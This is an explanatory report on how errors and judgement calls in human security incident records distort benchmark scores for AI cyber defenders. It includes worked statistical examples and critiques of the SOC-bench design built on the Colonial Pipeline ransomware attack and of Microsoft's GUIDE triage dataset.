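# Scoring AI cyber defenders when the human incident-response record is itself flawed

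## How errors in incident records become errors in scores

Researchers and companies compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key, and count how often each system's answers match the key. Several benchmarks now exist for AI cyber defenders, which sort security alerts, investigate intrusions or find out why an online service failed. When the tasks come from real incidents, the key is often based on what human responders decided or wrote down at the time. Those responders overlooked some attacks, mistook some harmless events for attacks, made judgement calls that a colleague might have made differently, and left blanks in their reports. An AI system can therefore lose points for a correct answer and gain points for repeating a human mistake.

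Some benchmark designers accept the human decisions as they stand, and some have experts relabel them. Others go back to the evidence when the system and the humans disagree, or stage their own attacks so that they know what happened.

This section distinguishes the record, the truth and the reference, which people often confuse. The record is what human responders decided or wrote about an incident. The truth is what happened, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The reference is the answer key that a benchmark designer scores against, and it may be the record, a corrected version of it, or something built separately. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) formally separates truth from record by giving each alert a ground-truth label, malicious or benign, and an analyst-assigned label, which stays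 empty if no analyst made a decision.

### From alert to report

The people who respond to attacks on an organisation usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team of typically two to ten people that watches the organisation's systems, often around the clock. They see those systems through telemetry, which consists of logs from computers, captures of network traffic and alerts from security tools. A central security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects the telemetry and raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule.

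An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it shows a real attack and needs further work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how this work is usually divided. Tier-1 analysts, often junior, sort and prioritise the alerts. They pass the harder or more severe cases to tier 2 for investigation and repair. The most experienced people handle major incidents and look for threats that no alert has revealed.

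The tier-1 analyst closes or escalates the alert and records the verdict in a ticket. A true positive is an alert on a real attack, and a false positive is an alert raised in error. A benign positive is an alert on activity that is of the suspicious kind but proves harmless or authorised. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) calls this a benign trigger and gives the example of a weak encryption key on a server that is about to be retired and is no longer connected to the public network.

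If an intrusion turns out to be serious, the team gathers logs and disk images, reconstructs the events and writes a post-incident report. Yang and colleagues studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where investigations after an attack lasted 53 days on average and 253 days in one case. A benchmark designer can use any of the resulting records as a reference, from the tier-1 verdict to the final report.

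### Where the errors enter

The Illinois SOC had nine members. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitoring tool produced about 25,000 alerts a day, of which some 13,800 remained after automatic blocking handled the easy ones. Only 0.01% of all the alerts belonged to successful attacks. People in that position skim, and Ndichu and colleagues list the resulting habits, which include suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules and relying on the tool's severity scores.

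In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave each of 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to triage six real alarms from the analysts' own systems, or about five minutes per alarm. The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right. On the two alarms that concerned real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24, dismissed the threat four times and left one answer blank. They gave a correct reason for only 22 of their 60 correct verdicts. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or in the company's database of machines. This was an exercise in a single SOC, so the figures do not give the error rate of a live record, but they do suggest that the free text in a ticket is a less reliable reference than the verdict beside it.

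Even the reference in that experiment is inconsistent about one of the six alarms, which concerned a routine Windows connectivity check. Moosmann and colleagues scored it as a false positive, but in a footnote they write that the machine should never have produced such traffic and call it a true alarm.

Other errors come from missing telemetry. To reduce volume, the monitoring tool in Illinois combined many scanning alerts into one summary and dropped the list of machines scanned, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. They recovered many of the rest from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. They could not establish a cause for 23.7% of the alerts, and they say this group may include real attacks that the SOC missed. The centre's post-incident reports are also incomplete. Of 227 reports on successful attacks over twenty years, 78%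 identify how the intruder got in and 54% identify when the attack began. This may be partly because few people like writing them. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, who described incident reporting as tedious. One engineer at a firm that runs security for other companies said, "It is not an analyst's favorite task. Thus, the quality varies."

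Some differences between labels are not errors, because triage follows local convention. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, trained and tested an AI triage system on the daily decisions of analysts at a large enterprise. They state that these labels reflect the enterprise's own assets and risk tolerance, not a universal ground truth. The correct label can also change over time. Analysts may have to escalate alerts about an internet address until the firewall starts blocking it, after which they can safely dismiss them. Two alerts with the same content can therefore carry opposite labels that were both correct when assigned.

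An outsider may be unable to reproduce a verdict without the local knowledge behind it. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Big encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who has not seen the backup schedule. Missing local knowledge can mislead people too. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

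These errors last when nobody looks at the alert again. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a real attack that an analyst dismisses continues undetected. The mistaken dismissal also stays in the record. When tier 1 escalates a false alarm, however, a tier-2 analyst will examine it and can correct the ticket. Missed attacks therefore probably remain uncorrected in a record more often than false alarms do, although how much more often will vary between SOCs.

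### Facts, judgements and actions

A benchmark designer can ask factual questions, such as whether the intruder stole data, how they got in, and when the attack began. The correct answers depend on what happened, not on what the responders believed. If the record has the wrong date, later evidence can correct it.

Whether to escalate or close an alert is a judgement that depends on the evidence available at the time. An analyst who closes an alert that looks in every way like routine maintenance has judged well, even if an intruder turns out to have caused it. An analyst who escalates every alert would be right about that intruder without using any judgement. The eventual outcome is therefore a poor reference for scoring these decisions. A single analyst's verdict is also a poor reference, because competent people can disagree about the same evidence.

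Questions about action, such as which machine to isolate, are also hard to score because the record shows what the responders did and what followed, not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Several actions may have been good enough. Practitioners also weigh the risks differently. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues considered automated countermeasures too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these questions in one design, with tasks on data theft, early detection and containment.

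An intrusion at the Illinois centre shows how far apart the answers can be. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker reached a database server on which one account had no password. Yang and colleagues found that no alert fired before or during the break-in. Two minutes after getting in, the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began scanning outside machines. The scanning set off 1,100 alerts on that server alone in under four hours. An analyst noticed at 07:11 and cut the server off. About an hour later, the team confirmed that one of the files was malicious. The disk image for the forensic examination was not ready until 23 December.

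It later emerged that the same attacker had scanned the centre on five separate days about a month earlier, raising an alert each time. A designer who works backwards from the final report could label those five alerts as the start of a successful attack. But the centre's automatic blocking handled more than 3.8 million scanning alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and no responder could have inferred from these five which scanner would return and find the open account. The label is factually correct, but using it to score the choice between escalating and closing the alerts would penalise a defender for a sound decision to close them.

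Hindsight also causes problems in staged data. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage benchmark from a recorded attack exercise whose designers had labelled every event. Three of its 225 attack alerts rest on a log line that also appears elsewhere in the data with the opposite label, differing only in the time and a process number. A defender cannot identify these three as attacks from the line alone, but may be able to from the surrounding activity.

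### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 show real attacks. The analysts catch 80 of the attacks and close the other 20 as harmless. They also mark 45 of the 900 harmless alerts as attacks.

| | Marked as attack in the record | Marked as harmless in the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really an attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
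| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A benchmark designer uses the record as the answer key to test a perfect defender, one that flags exactly the 100 real attacks. The usual measures are recall (also called sensitivity), the share of attacks that the system flags; precision, the share of its flags that are attacks; and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The key lists 125 attacks, and the defender flags 80 of them, so its recall is 64%. Only 80 of its 100 flags match attacks in the key, so its precision is 80%. Its F1 is 0.71.

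A second system scores 100% on all three measures because it copies the analysts' verdict on every alert. It actually misses 20 attacks and raises 45 false alarms, which gives it a true recall of 80%, a precision of 64% and, again, an F1 of 0.71.

The perfect defender loses its recall in an unexpected place. The 20 attacks that the analysts missed cost it precision, because its correct flags on them count as false alarms. What drags its recall down is the analysts' 45 false alarms, each of which the key counts as an attack that the defender failed to flag. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived the general rule for medical tests. If the test and the reference err independently, the apparent sensitivity falls short of the true one by

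(1 − p) × (1 − s) × J / r

where p is the share of cases that are truly positive, s is the reference's specificity (the share of harmless cases that it clears), r is the share of cases that it marks as positive, and J is the test's own sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. For the perfect defender J is 1, and the shortfall is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 / 0.125 = 0.36, which takes recall from 100% to 64%.

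By the same rule, a perfect defender's apparent recall falls when attacks are rarer. Suppose the analysts keep the same error rates but only 10 of the 1,000 alerts are attacks. They would then catch 8 attacks and raise about 50 false alarms, and the perfect defender's apparent recall would drop to about 14%. In the Illinois data, real attacks are far rarer than 10 in 1,000.

### Random errors and shared errors

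A low score for a perfect system would matter less if every system lost ground in the same way, because the ranking would survive. Under certain conditions it does. Take a task with yes-or-no answers, a system that is right on a share a of the cases, and a reference that is wrong on a share e. Let the reference's errors be random, symmetric (as likely on attacks as on harmless alerts) and independent of the system's errors. The system matches the reference when both are right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the cases. It also matches when both are wrong, on a share (1 − a)e, because with only two possible answers two wrong ones coincide. Hence

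apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the reference is wrong 10% of the time, a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%. A perfect system scores 90%, and a coin toss still scores 50%.

The right-hand side can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e), so error in the reference multiplies every gap between two systems by 1 − 2e. The ten points between the two systems above become eight. The order stays the same as long as the reference is right more often than wrong. But to tell the two systems apart with the same confidence, the designer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases as with an error-free reference, or about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

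Each of the conditions matters. In the worked example the analysts' errors are not symmetric, since they mislabel 20% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless alerts. Suppose one system catches all 100 attacks but raises 8 false alarms, and another catches 91 attacks and raises none. The first is slightly more accurate, with 8 mistakes against 9. But when both are scored against a record with those error rates, the second scores higher on average, 93.0% to 92.8%, even if all the errors are independent. This happens because the record is wrong more often about attacks, so catching an attack adds less to the score than avoiding a false alarm.

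Scores are distorted much more when a system and the reference are wrong on the same cases, which statisticians call correlated error. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented alerts, the record contains 65 errors. System A makes 40 mistakes, 3 of them on alerts that the record also has wrong, which is about as many as chance would produce. System B makes 70 mistakes, and 60 of them are the same mistakes the analysts made.

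| | Mistakes | Mistakes shared with the record | True accuracy | Accuracy against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 3 | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| System B | 70 | 60 | 93.0% | 98.5% |

System A is three points better than system B but scores more than eight points worse. A smaller overlap in errors would also reverse the ranking. A system matches the record only when both are right or both are wrong, so each mistake they share removes two disagreements. The weaker system therefore scores higher once its extra shared mistakes exceed half of its extra mistakes. System B makes 30 more mistakes than system A, so 19 shared ones would have been enough. Subtil and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sensitivity and specificity. Independent errors can only lower a useful test's score or leave it unchanged, whereas correlated errors add a term that can raise or lower it.

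There are good reasons to expect AI defenders to share analysts' mistakes, and the most direct is training. According to Ndichu and colleagues, systems that filter alerts commonly learn from analysts' past triage decisions, and *CORTEX* (2025) cites one, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically. Such a system learns the analysts' blind spots along with their skill. If the designer then takes the reference from the same analysts, the system earns points for sharing those blind spots.

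A system can also come to share the record's errors in ways other than training. Two medical tests tend to err on the same cases when both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, and a person and a program that read the same logs are likely to have the same trouble detecting a quiet intrusion. AI can also influence the record itself. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues that the practitioner's SOC was testing language models for writing the text of incident reports, and later said that the tool was in production use. A reference made from such reports would favour systems that resemble the one that wrote them.

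If a designer knows the error rates of the reference, statistical methods can estimate the true accuracy from the apparent accuracy. These methods rely on an assumption about how much the AI's errors overlap with the reference's, which the designer can't check from the score alone.

### Agreement and correctness

A score against the record measures agreement with the people who made the record, and sometimes that is what the buyer wants. A company that plans to hand routine triage to an AI system may care most that the system closes what its own analysts would close, following the company's conventions and tolerance for risk. For that purpose, Chen and colleagues chose a suitable reference, and a system that copied the analysts in the worked example would deserve its 100%.

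The same number becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of correctness. Chen and colleagues require their system to reach 100% recall on a set of past alerts before it may close any alert on its own, and they describe this as a safeguard against missed threats. Because the labels are the analysts' decisions, the requirement does guarantee that the system would not have dismissed any alert in that set that the analysts escalated. But if the analysts dismissed a real attack, the labels mark it as harmless, and the system gains accuracy by dismissing it too.

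The gap between the two readings grows as systems improve. When a system is much worse than the analysts, most of its disagreements with them are its own mistakes, and the score is a fair guide to its quality. Once it is better than they are, most of the disagreements are errors in the record. System A disagrees with the record on 99 of the 1,000 alerts, and the record is wrong on 62 of those. A designer who has only the score would count all 99 as failures. To find the 62, someone has to go back to the evidence on all 99 alerts and judge each one again.

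## SOC-bench: the Colonial Pipeline response as the gold standard

A benchmark designer can avoid judging every case again by accepting the existing human process as the standard. Cai and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University make this the first principle of SOC-bench, a benchmark design from March 2026. They base the benchmark on one incident, the May 2021 ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them.

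SOC-bench is a conceptual design. The paper sets out tasks and scoring rules but reports no results for any AI system, so the only way to see what scores the rules would produce is to apply them by hand.

Most security benchmarks test either attacking skills or a single defensive task, such as extracting suspicious addresses from a threat report. Cai and colleagues argue that a collection of single tasks is not the same as an incident response, because each team in a real response depends on what the others find.

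### Principles and tasks

The design has five principles:

- The SOC as it exists today is the gold standard, except that humans only supervise.
- AI systems get no hints about how the tasks depend on one another.
- AI systems may go beyond imitating humans, so graders look at outcomes and ignore how a system reached them.
- Real response systems are imperfect.
- The benchmark does not depend on any current AI technique.

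SOC-bench has five tasks. Four are worth 100 points each, and in the fifth, containment, an AI system can earn up to 100 points in every 30-minute stage of the incident.

| Task | What the AI system must work out | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fox (early detection) | Whether activity on several machines is one large attack, and whether it looks like ransomware | 39 for scale, 39 for type, 22 for a summary |
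| Goat (file forensics) | Which files are encrypted, how badly each machine is affected, whether the attacker deleted backup snapshots, and which program did the encrypting | 90 for the findings, 10 for a summary |
| Mouse (data theft) | Whether data left the network, when, how much, from which machines and by which protocols | 20 for each answer |
| Tiger (attribution) | Which data sources matter, how the attack unfolded and where it began | 15, 35 and 50 |
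| Panda (containment) | What to isolate, block or shut down | 20 for actions, 40 for targets, 40 for reasoning |

### The attack and the response

The most detailed public account is *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), which Colonial's chief executive at the time gave to a committee of the House of Representatives. He said that an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network just before 5:00 on Friday 7 May. The employee notified the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of line were closed. The company began returning the lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May.

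Blount had answered senators' questions under oath the day before. In the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the committee's chairman says that before the note appeared, the attackers stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the company's systems. The pipeline normally carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and one senator said the halt left nearly 16,000 filling stations without fuel.

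### The case for the existing process

Designers who invent an attack for a benchmark may make it neater than a real one, or give it clues that suit a particular tool. Cai and colleagues therefore allow only an attack that has already happened, and only types of data that SOCs commonly collect.

SOC-bench also requires that AI systems know no more about the attacker than the human team did, and face the same uncertainty. This guards against the hindsight problem seen with the Illinois scanning alerts. Comparing the two is fair because both have the same evidence and the same gaps in it.

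The human process also contains knowledge that an outside designer lacks, such as which machines the business can't do without and who may switch them off. At Colonial, every employee had the authority to stop work if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk. An expert writing an ideal response from scratch might overlook a rule like that.

Using a famous incident, though, makes it hard to limit the AI system to the information the responders had. Reports of the Colonial attack have been public since 2021, and a language model trained on them may have learned that the attackers probably came in through an old virtual private network (VPN) account, which allowed remote access and which the company had not meant to keep in use. Half of the points in the attribution task are for identifying the entry point with supporting evidence. A model that had learned the answer would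 still have to find the evidence, but it could start looking in the right place. The designer could change the entry point, but the scenario would then differ from the real attack.

### Conditions and answers

The existing process can serve as a standard by setting the conditions of the test, meaning the attack, the data and the limits on what the defender knows. It can also serve as one by supplying the answers. All four examples that Cai and colleagues use to explain "gold standard" concern conditions. On that reading, the standard is compatible with the principle that AI may go beyond imitating humans, because the AI system faces what the humans faced and is free to do better.

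Using the human decisions as the answer key conflicts with leaving AI systems free to go beyond what humans did. A system can use any method to reach the answers in the key, but it scores no higher for finding a better answer.

One of the benchmark's principles is that real response systems are imperfect, but the examples given all concern inputs. Cai and colleagues mention false alarms, missed detections and delays in automated alerts, and useful data that nobody collects, such as measurements of a processor's energy consumption. They do not mention an analyst who dismisses a real attack or a team that isolates the wrong server. The AI system therefore has to cope with flawed evidence, but the principles include no safeguard against flawed human decisions in the answer key.

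Colonial's response shows why such a safeguard matters. The company learned of the attack from the attackers' note, after they had stolen and encrypted data. If the human performance were the standard for early detection, an AI system could match it without detecting anything before the note appeared.

For that task, Cai and colleagues ask for the earliest feasible detection, without relying on anything the attacker discloses. In the attribution task, they deduct five points from a system that cites help-desk tickets as evidence, because by the time users complain, the attack has already succeeded. Both tasks set a higher standard than Colonial achieved.

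Colonial's decision to pay a $4.4 million ransom on 8 May remains disputed, and the FBI advises victims not to pay. Blount called it the hardest decision of his 39-year career and told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he respected those who disagreed. SOC-bench has no task on ransom payments, but a designer who took the entire response as the gold standard would have to mark paying as correct.

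### What "ground truth" means in the paper

Cai and colleagues use "ground truth" in three senses. In their list of definitions, it means the facts of the attack that investigators establish afterwards. In the containment task, it means the optimal response at each 30-minute stage. The same task also requires all expected outcomes to follow the real Colonial incident. In this report's terms, these are the truth, an expert judgement and the record.

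The file forensics task covers questions of fact, such as which files the attackers encrypted, and its reference answers don't come from the responders. Graders have copies of representative files from before and after the attack and can compare them byte by byte.

The facts of the incident, the optimal response and Colonial's real response can require different answers for containment. The facts include things that no responder could have known at the time, and the optimal response depends on an expert's view of the evidence. The paper shows what a containment report should look like but does not publish the answer key for any stage, so it is unclear which of the three would decide the score when they differ.

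### Sources for the network and the response

Cai and colleagues write that their network is "faithfully derived from post-incident data and telemetry". The only source they cite for it is Wikipedia's article on the attack. For the containment task, they cite two web pages about the incident from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of Energy. They also cite an advisory on DarkSide, the criminal group behind the attack, and general incident-response guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their reference list contains no forensic report from Colonial or Mandiant, the firm that investigated the attack, and no collection of Colonial's logs.

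Such material may be impossible to get. Blount promised to cooperate with senators who wanted Mandiant's findings, but said they shouldn't be shared in a public forum because details of the company's strengthened defences would help attackers.

The designers will therefore have to create most of the telemetry themselves, and they already plan some departures from the original. In the attribution task, they add a newer type of security alert, which they call forward-looking, and plant distractions such as unrelated malware. These choices are reasonable for a test, but they weaken the claim that the benchmark reproduces what Colonial's staff saw, and therefore the argument for treating the staff's decisions as correct.

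In the SOC-bench network, the pipeline's control systems have only limited separation from the office network. This detail is invented, and it could decide the most important containment question, which is whether to halt the pipeline. Blount did not say in his testimony how well Colonial had separated its control systems from its office network. Halting the flow was prudent if the separation was weak, because the malware could easily have spread to the pipeline controls, but disconnecting the office network might have been enough if the separation was strong.

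### Scoring a containment decision

In the containment task, an AI system submits a short report at each stage, listing the actions it recommends and the machines, accounts or services they affect, and explaining its reasoning. Graders compare the actions and targets with the answer key and judge whether the reasoning is clear, logical and supported by the data. The table applies the published points to five kinds of report.

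| Report | Actions | Targets | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key, well supported | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Partly matches the key, well supported | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Matches the key, unsupported | 20 | 40 | −20 | 40 |
| Valid but different from the key, well supported | −20 | −20 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong and unsupported | −20 | −20 | −20 | −60 |

A system that finds a valid alternative and argues for it well receives 0 out of 100, while one that names the expected action without any good reason receives 40. The paper gives −80 as the lowest possible score for a stage. The missing 20 points presumably come from a "TrapPenalty" that Cai and colleagues include in the formula for the total but never define.

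Using the historical response as the answer key instead of the optimal one can reverse a system's score. Before anyone at Colonial had seen the ransom note, the attackers were copying files out of the network. Suppose that the logs from that stage contain enough evidence of the theft to justify action, and that an AI system blocks the transfer and explains why. The system scores 100 against the optimal key but 0 against the historical key, because Colonial did nothing at that stage. A second system that overlooks the theft and writes a plausible case for inaction could score 100 against the historical key.

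The historical key is also hard to divide into 30-minute stages. Blount's written testimony gives the times of the ransom note and the start of the shutdown, but not of the supervisor's order, which may have come before or after 5:30. A designer who places the order in the wrong stage would penalise a system twice for recommending the halt at the right moment, once for acting too early and again for not acting in the stage the key specifies.

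Cai and colleagues require the data to follow the real attack strictly, which creates a further difficulty in later stages. If an AI system isolates a server that Colonial left connected, the next batch of logs will still show the attackers using that server. The system then has to respond to an attack that its own decision might have stopped. It could repeat the order, look for why the isolation failed, or assume nobody carried out the order, and the rubric gives graders no guidance on any of these.

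### Was halting the pipeline the only correct action?

Shutting down the pipeline was Colonial's most consequential containment decision, and the available evidence suggests it was reasonable. Blount testified that when the company learned of the attack, it didn't know where it had started or how far it had spread. The supervisor wanted to keep the malware out of the network that controls the pipeline, if it wasn't already there. Blount called the shutdown the surest way to contain the damage and "absolutely the right decision". As chief executive, he had an interest in defending the company before Congress, but the senior Republican on the Senate committee also described disconnecting the operational systems as an appropriate response.

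In the Senate, Blount went further and said that if there was a "one percent chance" that the attackers had compromised the control network, it was worth shutting the pipeline down. This was probably a figure of speech and not an estimate. Taken literally, it can be tested with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the control network is compromised, L the harm that would follow if it is and the pipeline keeps running, and C the cost of halting. If a halt prevents all of that harm, it is the better choice when

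p × L > C

With p at 1%, L has to be more than 100 times C. The halt contributed to five days of disruption, during which drivers hoarded petrol and, by Blount's account, fought in queues. Only a very large accident would do 100 times as much harm, although sabotage of a fuel pipeline might.

Competent people could put different numbers into this formula. Someone who believed the two networks were poorly separated might set p at 20%, so L would only need to be five times C. Someone who knew DarkSide's habits might set p well below 1%, since Blount said the group typically does not attack control systems. A month after the attack, Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had reached Colonial's control network. The supervisor could not have known that at 5:30 a.m., so it does not make the halt a mistake.

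C is also uncertain, because it should include only the disruption that the halt caused. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company needed some of its damaged office systems to run the pipeline, so part of the outage might have happened even if nobody had ordered a shutdown.

Colonial had other options. Staff could have disconnected the office network from the control network and kept the lines running while people in the field watched the pressure gauges. They could also have halted the flow for a few hours, checked the control systems and restarted the unaffected lines. Colonial did run some small sections manually during the outage and considered doing so for the whole system, but the operations team judged that repairing the damaged computers would be quicker. It is not clear that any of these would have been better than a complete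 halt, but a competent defender could have recommended one of them on the evidence available that morning.

Suppose the correct action in the key for the stage is to halt the entire pipeline, and an AI system recommends disconnecting the office network and keeping the lines running. A strict grader would mark both the action and the target incorrect and award 0, while a more generous one might decide that the system had addressed part of the problem and award 70. The score would depend on how the grader interprets "partially correct".

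The company's options also depended on how well it had prepared. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), a federal regulator, later alleged that Colonial had not tested a communication plan for running the pipeline manually at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey. The law firm Vinson & Elkins' commentary *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* quotes the regulator's conclusion that Colonial "was not prepared for manual restart and operation". The allegation concerns the restart, not the decision to halt. But if it is correct, manual operation may have looked slow partly because Colonial had not practised it. A designer who copies the company's choices into the key would then treat the results of poor preparation as good judgement.

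### Data theft as a question of fact

The data theft task has none of these problems, because two competent investigators with complete evidence should reach the same answers. Cai and colleagues ask when data first left the network and how much left, and they accept answers within five minutes and 10 gigabytes of the reference. These margins are sensible for a theft of about 100 gigabytes over two hours, as at Colonial. Timestamps from different machines may differ by a minute or two, and the amount of data sent differs from the size of the files if the attacker compressed them.

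The margins also absorb small errors in the reference. If the reference puts the start of the theft four minutes too late, a system that gives the exact time still receives full marks. But a system whose answer is two minutes too early is six minutes from the reference and gets no points, while one whose answer is nine minutes too late is only five minutes away and gets all 20. Partial credit for near misses would reduce this disparity.

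Other parts of the task are scored more loosely. A system may list up to three machines too many or too few, so if the attackers used only one machine, a system that named it and three uninvolved ones would receive full marks. SOC-bench also covers only one incident, in which data was stolen, so a system can earn 20 points by answering "yes" when asked whether data theft occurred. Adding incidents without theft would fix this second problem.

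The public record is precise enough for only some of these questions. The figure of "nearly 100 gigabytes" is adequate for a margin of 10 gigabytes. Neither of Blount's appearances before Congress produced a start time for the theft, so the designers will need private logs or a simulated attack to set one to within five minutes.

### Other ways to score an action

Cai and colleagues recognise the problem with containment. In a part of the paper that AI systems are not supposed to see, they write that "Multiple actions can be valid", depending on the evidence, the organisation's priorities and the scope of the response. They conclude that experts will have to agree on "canonical" correct actions. The resulting answer key would be more considered than one based on Colonial's history alone, but it would still have only one answer for each stage, and a valid alternative would still score 0.

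SOC-bench's principle of scoring only outcomes works well for facts, since a system that dates the theft from firewall logs deserves the same credit as one that uses captured network traffic. It does not help in the containment task, where the "outcome" that graders score is the report, not what the recommended actions would have done to the attack. Scoring only the actions and targets would make matters worse for the valid alternative, which would lose the 40 points for its reasoning and end up with −40 out of a possible 60.

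A better remedy is to replace the single answer with a set of acceptable actions. Several experienced responders would examine only the evidence available at a given stage, without being told what Colonial did or how the attack ended. Each would say which actions they consider acceptable or harmful, and why. An AI system would earn full marks for any acceptable action and lose points only for a harmful one. If it proposed an action that none of the responders had considered, they would review it before the designer scored it.

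Such a list can quickly become unmanageable, because containment usually combines several measures, and ten optional measures give 1,024 combinations. The experts can more easily agree on what a good response must achieve, such as stopping the attackers from sending data out or reaching the control network, and on what it must avoid, such as cutting off fuel to hospitals and airports without strong evidence. Graders can then check any combination against those requirements. The experts have to set the requirements carefully, because a system might satisfy loose ones by disconnecting everything.

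A designer could also score an action by its consequences. This requires a simulated network that responds to the defender, so that isolating a server stops an attack from spreading through it. The designer can then measure how many files the attackers encrypt, how much data they steal and how long each service is down. This method would reward a system that finds a better response than any expert had thought of, so it best fits the principle that AI may go beyond imitating humans.

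But consequences depend partly on luck. Mandiant found no sign of an intrusion into the control network in the real incident, so a simulation of only that version of events might show that keeping the pipeline running was the better choice. The defender did not know at the time whether the malware had reached that network. A fairer method is to run each action through many versions of the attack that fit the evidence at the time, including some in which the malware has reached the control network, and average the losses. The designer must then decide how likely each version is, which brings back the disagreement about p.

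Someone also has to decide how many hours without fuel are as bad as a given risk of sabotage. That can't be settled by simulation, and different companies would reasonably decide it differently. The designer can at least tell every AI system the company's priorities in advance. A recommendation to halt the pipeline is easy to defend if the instructions include Colonial's rule that anyone may stop work when safety is in doubt, but much harder to justify if they require fuel to keep flowing unless there is evidence of an intrusion into the control network.

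## Microsoft's GUIDE dataset: customers' triage decisions as labels

GUIDE, a dataset that Microsoft released in 2024, uses the everyday triage decisions of about 6,100 organisations as its standard, whereas SOC-bench uses one company's response to one attack. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and two Microsoft colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE as the largest public collection of real security incidents.

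GUIDE covers two weeks in one geographic region. Its data come from customers of Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that gathers alerts from a company's computers, email, accounts and cloud services. The dataset contains about 13 million pieces of evidence, such as files, internet addresses and user accounts. This evidence belongs to 1.6 million alerts, which Microsoft's software groups into about 1 million incidents. An incident here is one or more related alerts, usually only a few, so most incidents are far smaller than the attack on Colonial.

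The customer's own analysts graded each incident as a true positive, benign positive or false positive. A system tested on GUIDE has to predict that grade.

### The split and the score

Freitas and Gharib put 70% of the incidents in a training file and 30% in a test file, with a similar mix of grades, organisations and detection rules in each. The test incidents therefore come from the same two weeks as the training incidents, and mostly involve organisations and rules that also appear in training. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter split, by time. It uses analysts' labels from one SOC, with eight weeks for training, the next two for validation and the week after that for testing. This is closer to real use, where a system has to handle alerts that arrive after its training.

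The recommended measure for GUIDE is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three grades, so the rarest grade counts for a third of the score. The usual reason for this choice, given in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), is that on imbalanced SOC data, a score that pools all the cases reflects almost only the most common class and hides poor results on the rare one.

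Freitas and Gharib published detailed results for their model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), in the region GUIDE comes from. The F1 column is calculated from their counts.

| Customer's grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 0.84 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 0.95 |
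| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 0.94 |

The macro-F1 is 0.91, and the model's grade matches the customer's on 93% of the incidents. These 9,160 incidents come from a separate sample, not the public test file. Freitas and Gharib kept at most 1,000 incidents in the sample for each combination of detection rules and grade, which reduces the number of repetitive cases. A researcher who runs a new model on the public file therefore can't compare the result directly with 0.91.

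The model's most serious mistake is grading a true positive as harmless. It did this with 220 of the 1,149 incidents that customers graded as true positives, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib describe the mistake as rare, at 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents.

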